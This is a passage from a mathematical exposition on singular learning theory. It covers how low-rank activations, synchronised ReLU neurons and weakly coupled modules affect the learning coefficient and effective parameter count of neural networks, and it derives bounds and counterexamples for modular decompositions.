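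Grigsby and colleagues also estimated how common such freedom is in untrained networks. They drew 5,000 random parameter settings for each of several architectures and computed the number of independent ways a small parameter change can alter the function. At depth 4, 25% of networks of width 5 and 66% of those of width 15 reached the maximum, and so showed no freedom beyond rescaling. At depth 6, the shares were 1% and 5%. Where the distribution of this number had several peaks, they were about one layer width apart. This spacing is consistent with some layer losing a dimension, which would free one weight for each unit in the next layer, but Grigsby and colleagues leave the cause open. The experiment covers only networks at initialisation, so it does not show whether training adds or removes freedom.

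### Activation times sensitivity

In a trained network, researchers can look for the same freedom in the derivatives. The weight W_ij connects activation a_j to preactivation p_i and affects the output only through p_i. By the chain rule,

∂f_k/∂W_ij = (∂f_k/∂p_i) · a_j.

The gradient of the output with respect to a weight is the product of the activation that the weight multiplies and the derivative of the output with respect to the preactivation that the weight contributes to. These derivatives form a matrix called the Jacobian.

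The Hessian of the behavioural loss consists of products of such gradients. At the original setting θ₀, its entry for parameters θ_a and θ_b is

H_ab = (2/n) Σ (∂f/∂θ_a) · (∂f/∂θ_b),

where the sum runs over the training inputs and the dot multiplies the two output vectors. Second derivatives of f do not appear, because they come multiplied by the change in the outputs, which is zero at θ₀. (Bushnaq and colleagues omit the factor of 2, which makes no difference to the rank.) Each entry is an inner product that measures how similarly two parameters affect the outputs across the data. A linear relation among the activations gives d′ combinations of weights with zero curvature, one for each unit of the next layer.

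Hebbar (2022), in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, arrived at this matrix by considering one gradient vector for each training input. Hebbar proposed that these vectors become linearly dependent when a network discards information that distinguishes its inputs. Suppose m inputs produce identical activations at some layer. Their gradients are then identical for all later weights and can differ only for the P earlier parameters, so the m gradients span at most P + 1 dimensions, however large m is. But in Hebbar's early experiments, on networks with about 20 parameters and four data points, the dimension of the solution set did not seem to predict which solution training found.

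A follow-up post in the same year took the matrix as a count of the network's independent features. Its example is a network that computes

f = θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂ cos x.

The gradient is (1, x, cos x), with one feature per parameter, and the Hessian contains the inner products of these features over the data. If one feature is a linear combination of the others on the data, the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue. For instance, if the data contain only x = 0 and x = π, then cos x equals 1 − 2x/π on both inputs, so raising θ₀ by 1 while lowering θ₁ by 2/π and θ₂ by 1 changes neither output. The post concluded that networks with fewer and smaller independent features sit in broader minima, at least as measured by second derivatives.

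A commenter objected that the calculation treats the output as a single number. With several outputs and a general loss, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the outputs appears between the two gradients in the product. It drops out only if it is a multiple of the identity, as it is for squared error. The post's author replied that a diagonal matrix would only give some outputs more weight than others. This is true, but the matrix for a softmax with the usual cross-entropy loss is not diagonal. The behavioural loss avoids this problem by using squared error.

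The commenter's other main objection was to the word "feature". In the example, the entries of the gradient look like features because the output is linear in the parameters, but in a deeper network they depend on the current parameter values. The author answered that a feature is a function from the input to the activation of a neuron, or of a combination of neurons. By that definition a_j is a feature, but the gradient also contains the sensitivity, so the rank of the Hessian depends on more than the features. The commenter also doubted that calculus valid for almost any smooth function could reveal much about neural networks. The factorisation into activation and sensitivity partly answers this, since it depends on the network having layers.

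### Directions that later layers do not read

Redundancy in the sensitivities has a similar effect on the Hessian. Suppose that moving the preactivations p(x) along some direction u has no first-order effect on any output, for any training input. A weight change can then move p(x) along u by an amount that depends on any one of the d activations, so each independent u gives the Hessian d zero eigenvalues. If the sensitivities span s of the d′ possible dimensions, there are d′ − s independent choices of u, which together give (d′ − s) × d zero eigenvalues.

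The two counts overlap. With ten units in each layer, r = 3 and s = 4, low-rank activations give 70 zero eigenvalues and low-rank Jacobians give 60, which add up to 130 although there are only 100 weights. Each gradient is a product of a vector from a 3-dimensional space and one from a 4-dimensional space, so the gradients span at most 12 dimensions. That leaves at least 88 zero eigenvalues, 42 of which appear in both counts.

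A zero eigenvalue from the Jacobians may not correspond to a free direction, because a sensitivity is a derivative and holds only for tiny changes. For example, if a single weight θ multiplies a constant activation of 1 and the next unit squares its input, the output is f = θ². Its sensitivity to the preactivation is 2θ, so at θ = 0 both the sensitivity and the Hessian are zero. But moving θ away from 0 changes the output. The behavioural loss is L = θ⁴, with λ = 1/4, so the weight is less constrained than an ordinary weight but is not free. Directions that come from low-rank activations don't have this problem, because moving along them leaves the preactivations unchanged.

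In a ReLU network, if the other layers stay fixed, the outputs are linear in one layer's weights as long as no neuron switches on or off for any training input. A change to those weights that has no first-order effect therefore has no effect at all until it is large enough to switch a neuron on or off. Activation functions that curve smoothly, such as tanh, do not guarantee this.

Bushnaq and colleagues state that if the Jacobian between two later layers loses rank, the Jacobian from any earlier layer to the output must also lose rank. This holds for linear networks with square, invertible weight matrices but can fail with ReLUs. Let the output be the sum of two ReLU neurons, ReLU(p₁) + ReLU(p₂). The output depends on the two activations only through their sum, so its gradient with respect to them is always (1, 1), which spans one dimension. Its gradient with respect to the preactivations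 is (1, 0) when only the first neuron is on and (0, 1) when only the second is, and these span two dimensions. A narrow channel late in a network therefore does not necessarily create free directions in the earlier weights. In this example, it does so only if the two neurons always switch on together.

### Neurons that switch on together

Bushnaq and colleagues call two ReLU neurons synchronised if they are on for exactly the same training inputs. Such a pair behaves like a linear layer that turns on and off as a unit, and a linear layer has many equivalent parameter settings.

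Let the two neurons have preactivations p₁ and p₂ and outgoing weights v₁ and v₂. While they are on, they contribute v₁p₁ + v₂p₂ to the next layer. For any number t,

v₁p₁ + v₂p₂ = (v₁ − t·v₂)p₁ + v₂(p₂ + t·p₁).

One can therefore add t times the first neuron's incoming weights to the second neuron's, and compensate by changing the first neuron's outgoing weights. If t is positive, p₂ + t·p₁ has the same sign as p₁ and p₂, so the second neuron is still active on the same inputs. A small negative t also works, provided that no preactivation is zero. Swapping the neurons' roles gives another free direction, so each synchronised pair has two free directions in addition to the ordinary rescaling of each neuron.

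For a whole layer, Bushnaq and colleagues group the neurons into blocks that share a firing pattern. A block of |S| neurons has |S|² free directions, one for each entry of the matrix that mixes them, so the layer has

Σ |S_a|²

in total. Ten neurons with ten different patterns have 10 free directions, all of them rescalings. Two blocks of five have 50, and a single block of ten has 100. In the last case, the weight matrices on either side act as one matrix, so the extra linear step adds nothing to the effective parameter count.

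The formula assumes that the preactivations in each block are linearly independent. If they are not, the count for low-rank activations may already include some of the free directions. Bushnaq and colleagues correct for this by replacing |S_a| with s_a, the number of dimensions that the block's preactivations span. This correction can remove too many directions. For example, if a block consists of two identical neurons, each with ten incoming and ten outgoing weights, their activations are equal, and this linear relation frees ten combinations of outgoing weights. Since s_a = 1, the corrected formula adds only one more free direction, but rescaling each neuron separately gives two, unless their outgoing weights are proportional. When a block's outgoing weight vectors are linearly independent, a direct count gives |S_a| · s_a additional free directions, instead of the corrected formula's s_a².

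Attention heads can have similar free directions. If two heads of width 64 always attend to the same positions on the training data, their value and output matrices can be mixed without changing the network's output on that data. This gives 2 × 64², or 8,192, free directions beyond those that every transformer has.

This freedom depends on the nonlinearity, unlike the freedom from low-rank activations. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that even rescaling a single neuron requires an activation function whose output scales by the same positive factor as its input, so rescaling fails for sigmoid and tanh. According to *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026), earlier work has completely characterised the redundancies of two-layer ReLU networks. For networks in general, Bushnaq and colleagues do not expect low-rank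 activations, low-rank Jacobians and synchronised neurons to account for all the degeneracy.

### Small signals

In trained networks, the unused directions of a layer almost always carry a small signal. Suppose one rotated coordinate of the activations has a root-mean-square size of σ, and the output has a sensitivity of about 1 to every preactivation. Changing a weight on that coordinate by δ then raises the behavioural loss by about δ²σ², so the loss stays below a cutoff ε as long as δ is less than about √ε/σ. At ε = 0.0001, this limit is 0.01 for a coordinate of size 1 and 10 for a coordinate of size 0.001.

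Bushnaq and colleagues therefore treat a coordinate as unused if σ is below √ε, and subtract d′ from the effective parameter count for each one. The strict learning coefficient is defined in the limit as ε goes to zero, where any nonzero σ eventually exceeds √ε. If the seven unused coordinates in the earlier example had a size of one millionth, all 70 weights could count again in that limit.

A parameter change with a small average effect can still have a large effect on a few inputs. If it shifts the output by 1 on one input in 10,000 and leaves the rest unchanged, the behavioural loss is only 0.0001. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, give evidence that language models contain directions like this. They approximated the Hessian for each weight matrix by averaging over activations and gradients separately. Under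 this approximation, the curvature of each direction is the product of an activation term and a gradient term. They then removed low-curvature components from three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, keeping 60% of the total curvature in the matrices they edited.

The edited model reproduced 3.4% of a set of memorised training passages exactly, down from 99.9% before the edit. It kept 66–74% of its original score on arithmetic-heavy tests and 95–106% on tests of logical reasoning. Removing a component is a much larger change than taking a small step along it, so this experiment does not measure the free directions themselves. But it shows that abilities researchers would want to explain can depend on flat directions. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the directions used for different memorised passages point different ways, so each has little curvature on average even if its curvature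 is high for its own passage.

### New inputs and weight decay

A direction that no training input uses may still matter for a new input. If the new input's activations have a component along that direction, the free weights multiply that component, and the output depends on the values those weights happen to have.

Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, analyze a single linear layer trained by gradient descent. Weights on directions with zero variance in the training data never move, so their random initial values affect the output on new inputs however long training lasts. When the variance is small but nonzero, the weight does move, but the time needed to learn it and the squared error it eventually picks up from noise in the labels are both inversely proportional to the variance.

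Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every training step, largely removes the dependence on initial values. The sum of the squared weights is the same in rotated coordinates, so the decay also shrinks the weights on the unused coordinates, where the training loss does not counteract it. With a decay of 0.01% per step, a free weight falls to about 37% of its starting value after 10,000 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that the trained network then does not respond to variation that was absent from the training data, which should help it generalise.

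Weight decay also changes which settings count as equally good during training, because moving along an otherwise free direction changes the penalty on large weights. Hebbar notes that this can shrink a surface of solutions to a single point. The behavioural loss contains no penalty, so the direction remains free under that loss. The penalised objective can therefore have a much higher λ than the behavioural loss at the same setting, even though the network has just as many redundant weights.

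## A module that reads a few variables from another

M₁ still turns its inputs into outputs, but M₂ now receives m activations from M₁ in addition to its own inputs. These mediating variables, v₁ to v_m, depend on M₁'s parameters θ₁. For now, the coupling weights that carry the variables to M₂ stay at their original values.

On each training input, the network's output is M₁(θ₁) followed by M₂(θ₂, v), where v is the list of mediating variables. Write θ₂⁰ and v⁰ for the original values. The behavioural loss is

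L_B = L₁(θ₁) + (1/n) Σ ‖M₂(θ₂, v) − M₂(θ₂⁰, v⁰)‖².

The second term depends on θ₂ directly and on θ₁ through v. The loss therefore no longer splits into one part for each module, and the sum rule for separate modules does not apply.

### The constrained loss

Bushnaq and colleagues look for the part of M₁'s freedom that survives the connection. M₁ touches the rest of the network only at its inputs, its outputs and its mediating variables. If moving along a free direction in θ₁ changes neither the outputs nor the mediating variables, nothing outside M₁ changes, so this direction cannot interact with a free direction in θ₂. To count only such directions, they define a constrained loss,

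C(θ₁) = L₁(θ₁) + (1/n) Σ Σ (vᵢ − vᵢ⁰)²,

where the sums run over the training inputs and the m variables. (Their printed equation has v₁ in every term, evidently a slip for vᵢ.) C is never smaller than L₁, so its learning coefficient λ_C is at least as large as λ₁, the learning coefficient of L₁.

The gap between λ_C and λ₁ can be large even when M₂ reads only one variable. Suppose M₁ contains a linear unit that no other part of M₁ uses, with ten incoming weights from ten linearly independent activations. If M₂ does not read the unit, all ten weights are free. If M₂ reads it as v, the penalty is the mean of (δ₁a₁ + … + δ₁₀a₁₀)² over the training inputs, where δⱼ is the change in the weight on activation aⱼ. Every nonzero change makes this mean positive, so the penalty contributes ten squares and raises λ_C by 5. One variable can remove ten free directions because the penalty applies to its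 value on every training input. If the ten activations span only three dimensions, the variable removes three directions. If v is already one of M₁'s outputs, it removes none, because L₁ contains the same term.

The number of variables also depends on where one draws the boundary between the modules. If the unit belongs to M₂ instead, its ten inputs become mediating variables and its ten weights become coupling weights. Bushnaq and colleagues begin their argument by saying that modules interacting through a single variable have only a slightly higher effective parameter count than separate ones. That may often be true, but having only one variable does not guarantee it.

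### An upper bound instead of an equality

Bushnaq and colleagues then state that, with the coupling weights fixed, the effective parameter count of the whole network is twice the sum of λ_C and λ₂. Here λ₂ is the learning coefficient of

L₂(θ₂) = (1/n) Σ ‖M₂(θ₂, v⁰) − M₂(θ₂⁰, v⁰)‖²,

which is M₂'s loss when the mediating variables keep their original values. Their reason is that free directions of C cannot interact with free directions of L₂. This is correct, and it means that any zero of C combined with any zero of L₂ gives a zero of L_B. But L_B may have other zeros, at which v changes and the network's output does not. The argument therefore supports an upper bound on λ, and equality needs a further assumption.

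The following derivation of the bound is a new calculation, not a result from their paper, and so are the counterexamples to equality after it. It assumes that M₂'s output changes at most K times as much as v does, for some constant K and for every θ₂ near θ₂⁰. The change in M₂'s output has two parts:

M₂(θ₂, v) − M₂(θ₂⁰, v⁰) = [M₂(θ₂, v) − M₂(θ₂, v⁰)] + [M₂(θ₂, v⁰) − M₂(θ₂⁰, v⁰)].

The length of the first bracket is at most K‖v − v⁰‖, and the mean square of the second is L₂. Write P for the penalty term in C, so that C = L₁ + P. Since (a + b)² is at most 2a² + 2b²,

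L_B ≤ L₁ + 2K²P + 2L₂ ≤ c(C + L₂), where c is the larger of 2 and 2K².

If C and L₂ are both below ε/(2c), then L_B is below ε. The low-loss volumes therefore satisfy

V(ε) ≥ V_C(ε/2c) · V₂(ε/2c),

and dividing the cutoff by a constant does not change an exponent, so

λ ≤ λ_C + λ₂.

The coupled pair has at least as many degrees of freedom as M₂ and the constrained M₁ have separately. This lower bound also holds for nonlinear couplings, as long as K exists. It covers only parameter settings that leave the coupling weights unchanged, so Bushnaq and colleagues do not conclude that more separated networks reliably have lower effective parameter counts.

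When two modules read from each other, each needs a constrained loss, as Bushnaq and colleagues note without working it out. M₂'s constrained loss adds a penalty for changes in the variables that M₁ reads, and each module's loss treats the variables it receives as frozen. In a feedforward network, the sum of the two constrained learning coefficients is still an upper bound on λ, because the crossings happen in order, their number is finite, and a change can grow by at most a constant factor between one crossing and the next. Since both modules now carry penalties, the guaranteed freedom is smaller than with one-way coupling.

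### Which nonlinearities satisfy the condition

A function is Lipschitz if, for some constant K, its output changes at most K times as much as its input. The smallest such K is its Lipschitz constant. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) lists ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and ELU (a smoothed relative of ReLU) among the functions for which K = 1 is enough. For a matrix, the Lipschitz constant is the largest singular value, which is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. When functions are chained, the Lipschitz constant of the whole is at most the product of their individual constants. If M₂ consists of two weight matrices with largest singular values 2 and 1.5 and a ReLU layer between them, its Lipschitz constant is at most 3.

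K affects the volume at a given cutoff but not the bound on λ. With K = 3, c is 18, so each module must meet a cutoff of ε/36. If λ_C + λ₂ = 9/2 and the volumes follow plain power laws, the guaranteed volume is smaller than V_C(ε) · V₂(ε) by a factor of 36^4.5, or about ten million. So even when the bound limits the exponent usefully, it gives little information about the absolute size of a low-loss region.

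The bound can fail if M₂ computes a function that is not Lipschitz, such as √|x|, which becomes infinitely steep at zero. Suppose v = θ₁x, with θ₁ originally zero, and M₂ outputs √|v| and has no parameters. The loss is proportional to |θ₁|, so the length of the low-loss interval is proportional to ε and λ = 1. The constrained loss is proportional to θ₁², so λ_C = 1/2. Since λ₂ = 0, the supposed upper bound is 1/2, which is half the true coefficient.

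Attention is a less obvious case because, as Kim and colleagues prove, ordinary dot-product attention is not Lipschitz if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. When the input at one position is zero, the output there can change at a rate proportional to the variance of the inputs at the other positions, and that variance has no limit. On a bounded set of inputs, however, attention is Lipschitz, as is every continuously differentiable function. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) treats the restriction to bounded inputs as unimportant in practice because a transformer has only finitely many possible inputs. The restriction matters even less for the learning coefficient, since the behavioural loss uses a fixed list of training inputs and the parameters stay near their original values.

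The constant can still be large. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) show in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that, on bounded inputs, the Lipschitz constant of self-attention over n tokens is at most a multiple of √n (√n is 32 for 1,024 tokens). They find that it does grow at this rate for reasonable lengths. Since c contains K², the cutoff that each module has to meet may shrink as 1/n.

### Losses with corners

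Lin's comparison result and sum rule, like most of singular learning theory, require an analytic loss. The loss of a ReLU network is not analytic because it has corners. Recent theorems still assume an analytic loss. For example, Muta and Imaizumi (2026) assume it in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* to rigorously prove the lower bound that the Hessian's rank sets on λ.

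The volume argument works without the assumption because it only compares sets. Every pair of settings with C and L₂ below ε/(2c) lies in the region where L_B is below ε, even if the three losses have corners. So the inequality between the volumes holds at every cutoff ε, even if V(ε) does not approach a simple power law.

Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, use the same property of ReLU to derive an upper bound on the free energy of a network with more layers than its task requires. They show that a ReLU layer never increases the distance between two vectors, and follow the effect of a parameter change through the network layer by layer. For bounded inputs, the coefficient of log n in the free energy is at most half the number of parameters in the smaller network that generated the data, no matter how many surplus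 layers the learner has.

On a finite training set, a ReLU network also has a well-defined λ. The parameter space divides into finitely many regions according to which neurons are on for which training inputs. Polynomial inequalities define these regions, and the loss is a polynomial within each. Lin allows parameter spaces with such boundaries, so each region that touches the zero-loss set has its own learning coefficient, and the smallest one determines λ for the whole space. The boundaries can affect the coefficient, as in Lin's example of xy² near the origin, where it is 2/3 in the wedge 0 ≤ x ≤ y and 1/2 in the wedge 0 ≤ y ≤ x.

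### Changes that M₂ can undo

The bound on λ is strict in the following network. M₁ has one weight and computes v = θ₁x. A fixed coupling weight of 1 passes v to a unit in M₂, and M₂ multiplies that unit's value by θ₂ to produce the output. (The fixed link is necessary because a weight that joined v directly to an activation in M₂ would itself be a coupling weight.) The original weights are both 1, so the network copies its input. With x scaled to have a mean square of 1,

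L_B = (θ₁θ₂ − 1)².

M₁ has no output of its own, so C = (θ₁ − 1)² and λ_C = 1/2. With v frozen, L₂ = (θ₂ − 1)² and λ₂ = 1/2, so λ_C + λ₂ = 1. But the loss is zero along the whole curve θ₁θ₂ = 1, since doubling θ₁ and halving θ₂ leaves the output unchanged. Near the original setting, θ₁θ₂ − 1 can serve as one of two local coordinates. The loss is the square of that coordinate and does not depend on the other, so λ = 1/2.

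Within the square where both weights are between 0.5 and 1.5, the settings with a loss below 0.0001 cover an area of about 0.016. The settings with C + L₂ below 0.0001 form a disc of area 0.0003, about fifty times smaller.

The connection between the modules creates this free direction. If either θ₁ or θ₂ is fixed, the other has no freedom. The constrained loss excludes the direction because v changes along the curve.

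More variables can create more of this freedom. Let M₁ compute m linear combinations of p inputs, v = W₁x, and let M₂ compute q outputs, W₂v, again behind a fixed link. Assume that both matrices have rank m and that the inputs are linearly independent on the data. Then C contributes mp squares and L₂ contributes mq, so

λ_C + λ₂ = m(p + q)/2.

Aoyagi's exact formula for linear networks gives

λ = (m(p + q) − m²)/2.

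The difference of m²/2 comes from the freedom to insert an invertible m × m matrix and its inverse at the link, for example between an attention head's value and output matrices. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024) study these changes of basis systematically in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*. They show that for every deep linear network, λ is half the codimension of the zero-loss set, where the codimension is the dimension of the parameter space minus the dimension of that set. For other analytic losses, half the codimension is only an upper bound on λ.

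With ten inputs, ten outputs and m mediating variables, the effective parameter count is m(20 − m). The first mediating variable therefore adds 19 effective parameters and the tenth adds only one, whereas the constrained sum increases by 20 for each. Because the effective count still rises with every added variable, the freedom created at the link weakens the case for having few mediating variables in this example but does not reverse it, although networks with different m also compute different functions.

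A nonlinearity at the link can remove most of this freedom. If M₂ applies a ReLU to each variable before W₂, only positive rescalings of the individual variables remain. If it applies tanh, no continuous rescaling remains. The table gives the counts for three mediating variables, ten inputs and ten outputs, assuming the weights have no other redundancy.

| What M₂ applies to each variable | Free directions created at the link | Effective parameter count | Twice the constrained sum |
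|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (linear) | 9 | 51 | 60 |
| ReLU | 3 | 57 | 60 |
| tanh | 0 | 60 | 60 |

### Changes that have no effect on M₂

Suppose that M₂ outputs θ₂ReLU(v − 1), where v = θ₁x, θ₁ = 0.5 and x lies between −1 and 1. Then v never exceeds 0.5, so the ReLU outputs zero on every training input. The output stays the same for any θ₁ between −1 and 1 and any θ₂, so the loss is zero throughout the neighbourhood and λ = 0. The constrained loss still penalises changes in v, which gives λ_C = 1/2, and the sum is 1/2.

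Aoyagi's method for ReLU networks removes units that are inactive on every input before it computes a learning coefficient. In one example, two inputs are never negative and a unit computes ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ − 1). The unit always outputs zero, so Aoyagi removes its two incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight.

More often, M₂ responds to a variable on only some inputs. In the example of the unit with ten incoming weights, M₂ could apply ReLU(v − 1) with its own parameters fixed. If v exceeds 1 on only part of the data, and the ten activations span three dimensions on that part, small changes to the weights affect the output in only three independent ways. On the rest of the data, v only has to stay below 1 to leave the output unchanged. The connection therefore removes three free directions, while the constrained loss removes ten.

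Trying to correct this by penalising changes in M₂'s output, with θ₂ fixed at its original value, instead of changes in v can make the sum too low. In the series network with loss w₁²w₂², let M₁ contain w₁ and M₂ contain w₂, and start with both at zero. Fixing either weight at zero leaves the other free, so the revised penalty and L₂ are both zero. The revised sum is therefore 0, although the true λ is 1/2. The original constrained loss is w₁², which gives the correct answer, λ_C + λ₂ = 1/2 + 0. It keeps w₁ at zero, so only the arm of the cross along which w₂ is free is counted.

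### The size of the overestimate

The constrained sum is exact at the centre of this cross, but not for the corresponding network with several variables. If w₁ and w₂ are instead d × d matrices, both zero, and the correct output is zero, then L₂ is again zero and C contributes d² squares, so the constrained sum is d²/2. Kurumadani's general upper bound is also d²/2 here. The exact value is 3d²/8 if d is even and (3d² + 1)/8 if d is odd.

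With d = 10, the constrained sum gives 100 effective parameters, while the true count is 75. The extra freedom comes from dividing the mediating variables between the modules. M₁ can write to a five-dimensional subspace of the ten while M₂ reads only the complementary directions, so the output is zero even though both matrices are nonzero. These zero-loss settings form a 125-dimensional set in the 200-dimensional parameter space, compared with 100 dimensions when M₁'s matrix must be zero.

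With tanh units, the gap can grow faster. For a network with one input, H tanh units and one output that has to learn the zero function, Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, quotes the exact value

λ = (H + s² + s)/(4s + 2),

where s is √H rounded down. Take the weights into the units as M₁ and the weights out of them as M₂, with a fixed link between. At the setting where all weights are zero, the constrained sum is H/2. It equals λ for one unit. For four units it is 2, while λ is 1, and for 100 units it is 50, while λ is 5.

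Watanabe also shows how much of a network's freedom can depend on both layers changing together. With 100 inputs, 10,000 tanh units and 100 outputs, the learning coefficient λ is 500,000 if the weights into the units stay at random values and only the outgoing weights learn. If both sets learn, λ is at most about 13,737, despite twice as many trainable parameters. The layers are not weakly coupled, since 10,000 variables link them, but the comparison shows that one cannot infer the total λ from the freedom that one module has while the other stays fixed.

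### When the sum is exact

The constrained sum gives the exact λ if M₁'s outputs determine the mediating variables closely enough that L₁ is at least some positive constant times the penalty P. A small L_B then forces both L₁ and the change in v to be small. Any remaining error in M₂'s output must come almost entirely from θ₂, so L₂ must be small too. L_B and C + L₂ are therefore each at most a constant times the other, and they have the same λ. λ_C also equals λ₁, so the connection removes no freedom and λ = λ₁ + λ₂, as for separate modules.

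If M₁ in the copying network also sends θ₁x to an output of its own, the loss becomes (θ₁ − 1)² + (θ₁θ₂ − 1)². Changing θ₂ can no longer make up for a change in θ₁, and λ rises from 1/2 to 1, the constrained sum.

Equality can also hold when M₁ has no outputs. For example, if M₂ adds v = θ₁x₁ to its own θ₂x₂, the loss is the same as for two modules that share an output, so the sum is exact unless x₁ and x₂ are perfectly correlated.

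For a general nonlinear network with an analytic loss, the exact value is at least half the rank of the Hessian and at most the constrained sum. In the copying network without the extra output, these bounds are 1/2 and 1, and the exact value is 1/2. For three variables with tanh at the link, both bounds are 30, so the exact value is also 30.

### Measuring the modules separately

Researchers can estimate a learning coefficient for a single component of a trained network. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) define a weight-refined coefficient, which uses the volume of low-loss settings when only that component's weights vary. They estimate it with the usual sampler, restricted to those weights. In a small language model, they found that second-layer attention heads with higher estimates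 tended to memorise more of the common token sequences in the data.

The weight-refined coefficient of M₂ for the behavioural loss is exactly λ₂, because v cannot change while θ₁ is fixed. For M₁ it can be lower than λ_C, because with θ₂ fixed it measures only the effect of θ₁ on the outputs and omits changes in v that M₂ does not pass on. The sum of the two coefficients therefore may not equal the total or even be an upper bound on it. In the series network with both weights at zero, each coefficient is 0 but the total is 1/2. In the copying network, each coefficient is 1/2 and the total is also 1/2. To estimate λ_C, the sampler would need to add a penalty on changes in the mediating variables to M₁'s own loss.

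## Weak connections at a finite level of precision

The constrained loss penalises changes in every mediating variable equally, whether M₂'s output depends on the variable strongly or hardly at all. Suppose M₁ has a parameter u, originally zero, that affects only the mediating variable v = ux. M₂ adds wv to its output, where w is the coupling weight. If x has a mean square of 1, the behavioural loss is

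L = w²u².

Let u range from −1 to 1. Without the connection, u is free. If the connection has weight w, the loss is below ε only when |u| is below √ε/w. For ε smaller than w², this interval has length 2√ε/w. The weight changes the length of the interval but not the exponent of ε, so λ = 1/2 for every nonzero w. As ε approaches 0, a weight of 10⁻⁶ therefore removes as much freedom as a weight of 1, although it has no effect when ε is above 10⁻¹².

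The same holds for a whole module. Multiplying the penalty on a mediating variable by a positive constant leaves λ_C unchanged, by Lin's comparison result, so weak coupling can preserve more of M₁'s freedom than strong coupling only at a finite cutoff.

### The learning coefficient at a cutoff

Bushnaq and colleagues drop the limit from the definition of the learning coefficient and use

λ(ε) = ε · d/dε log V(ε).

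λ(ε) is the slope of log V against log ε at the chosen cutoff, and the effective parameter count at that cutoff is 2λ(ε). In the example, λ(ε) is 0 when ε is above w² and 1/2 when ε is below w². The cutoff is finite because a network trained for a finite time implements some algorithm plus noise, and two networks that differ only in the noise should count as the same. Bushnaq and colleagues leave the choice of ε open. For networks trained on one task from different random seeds, they suggest a cutoff about as large as the variance between the seeds.

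The number of data points, n, also helps set the cutoff. A Bayesian learner weights each parameter setting by exp(−nL), so loss differences much smaller than 1/n hardly affect it. Urdshals and colleagues reach the same scale through data compression. In their setup, a sender names a network from a finite list, then encodes the dataset using that network's predictions. The list contains a network within ε of every possible one. A smaller ε shortens the encoded data but requires a longer list, which lengthens the network's name. The best ε shrinks in proportion to 1/n, because n data points cannot justify finer distinctions. For 10,000 data points, this suggests a cutoff of the order of 0.0001. But the constant of proportionality can be large. When V(ε) follows a power law, the learner's average excess loss is about λ/n, which is far above 1/n for a network with many effective parameters.

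Sampling estimates of λ also have a finite resolution, set by nβ. Without the tether, the estimate is exactly an average of λ(ε) over all cutoffs, with weights proportional to V(ε) · exp(−nβε). Raising nβ moves the average towards smaller cutoffs. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, call the inverse temperature a "resolution dial" and prove a related result about patterns in the training data. They decompose a distribution of token sequences into components called modes, then compare the estimates with and without the weak modes. If removing these modes barely changes the model's average gradients and log-probabilities, the difference between the two estimates has an upper bound that grows with nβ.

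The theorem also requires a strong enough tether. Chen and Murfet cite settings of nβ = 10 and γ = 300 from work on a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. With these settings, the gradient of the loss must have a Lipschitz constant below 30. The estimate also detects weak connections poorly at nβ = 10. In the example above, without a tether, a connection of weight 0.1 would contribute about 0.03 to the estimate, instead of the 0.5 it contributes in the limit.

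### A small quadratic term

The illustration of λ(ε) that Bushnaq and colleagues give has one parameter. Writing u for that parameter, to keep w for coupling weights, the loss is

L = c²u² + u⁴,

where c is much smaller than 1. The quadratic term acts like a weak connection to a parameter that already has a quartic cost. The two terms are equal at u = c, where each is c⁴, so the behaviour changes at a cutoff of order c⁴:

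- For ε far above c⁴, the quartic term dominates, V(ε) ≈ 2ε^(1/4) and λ(ε) ≈ 1/4.
- For ε far below c⁴, the quadratic term dominates, V(ε) ≈ 2√ε/c and λ(ε) ≈ 1/2.

λ(ε) changes gradually with ε. If the low-loss interval ends at u, differentiating gives λ(ε) = (c² + u²)/(2c² + 4u²), which equals 1/3 at ε = 2c⁴. For c = 0.1, λ(ε) rises from 0.26 at ε = 0.01 to 0.495 at ε = 10⁻⁶.

The paper prints different exponents, with the crossover at c^(1/4) and the small-ε volume as 2√ε/c². For c = 0.1, the crossover would then be at a cutoff of 0.56 instead of about 0.0001. At ε = 0.01, this would give λ(ε) ≈ 1/2, nearly twice the true value. This error does not affect the example's point that a small term matters only below some cutoff.

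### The logarithmic rule

To compare one strong connection with several weak ones, Bushnaq and colleagues give each mediating variable vᵢ a single coupling weight wᵢ and hold these weights fixed. They then weight the penalties in the constrained loss:

C_w(θ₁) = L₁(θ₁) + Σ wᵢ² Pᵢ,

where Pᵢ is the mean squared change in vᵢ over the training inputs. No term can be negative, so C_w can be below ε only if every Pᵢ is below ε/wᵢ². A weak connection therefore constrains its variable to a looser cutoff.

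Now write a weight as a power of the cutoff, w = ε^k, with k between 0 and 1/2. The looser cutoff is then ε^(1−2k). Suppose that a connection of weight 1 would remove γ̃ degrees of freedom, meaning that it multiplies the low-loss volume by ε^(γ̃/2). With weight w, the factor is ε^((1−2k)γ̃/2), so the connection removes

γ = (1 − 2k) γ̃ = (1 − 2 log w / log ε) γ̃.

The cost falls to zero at w = √ε and stays there for smaller weights. If v is about 1 in size, deleting such a connection raises the loss by at most about ε, so at this cutoff the network behaves as though the connection did not exist.

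At ε = 0.0001, a connection of weight 1 counts fully, one of weight 0.1 counts half as much, and one of weight 0.01 doesn't count at all. Two connections of weight 0.1 therefore count as much as one of weight 1. In general, two connections of weights w₁ and w₂, both above √ε, count as much as a single connection of weight w₁w₂/√ε.

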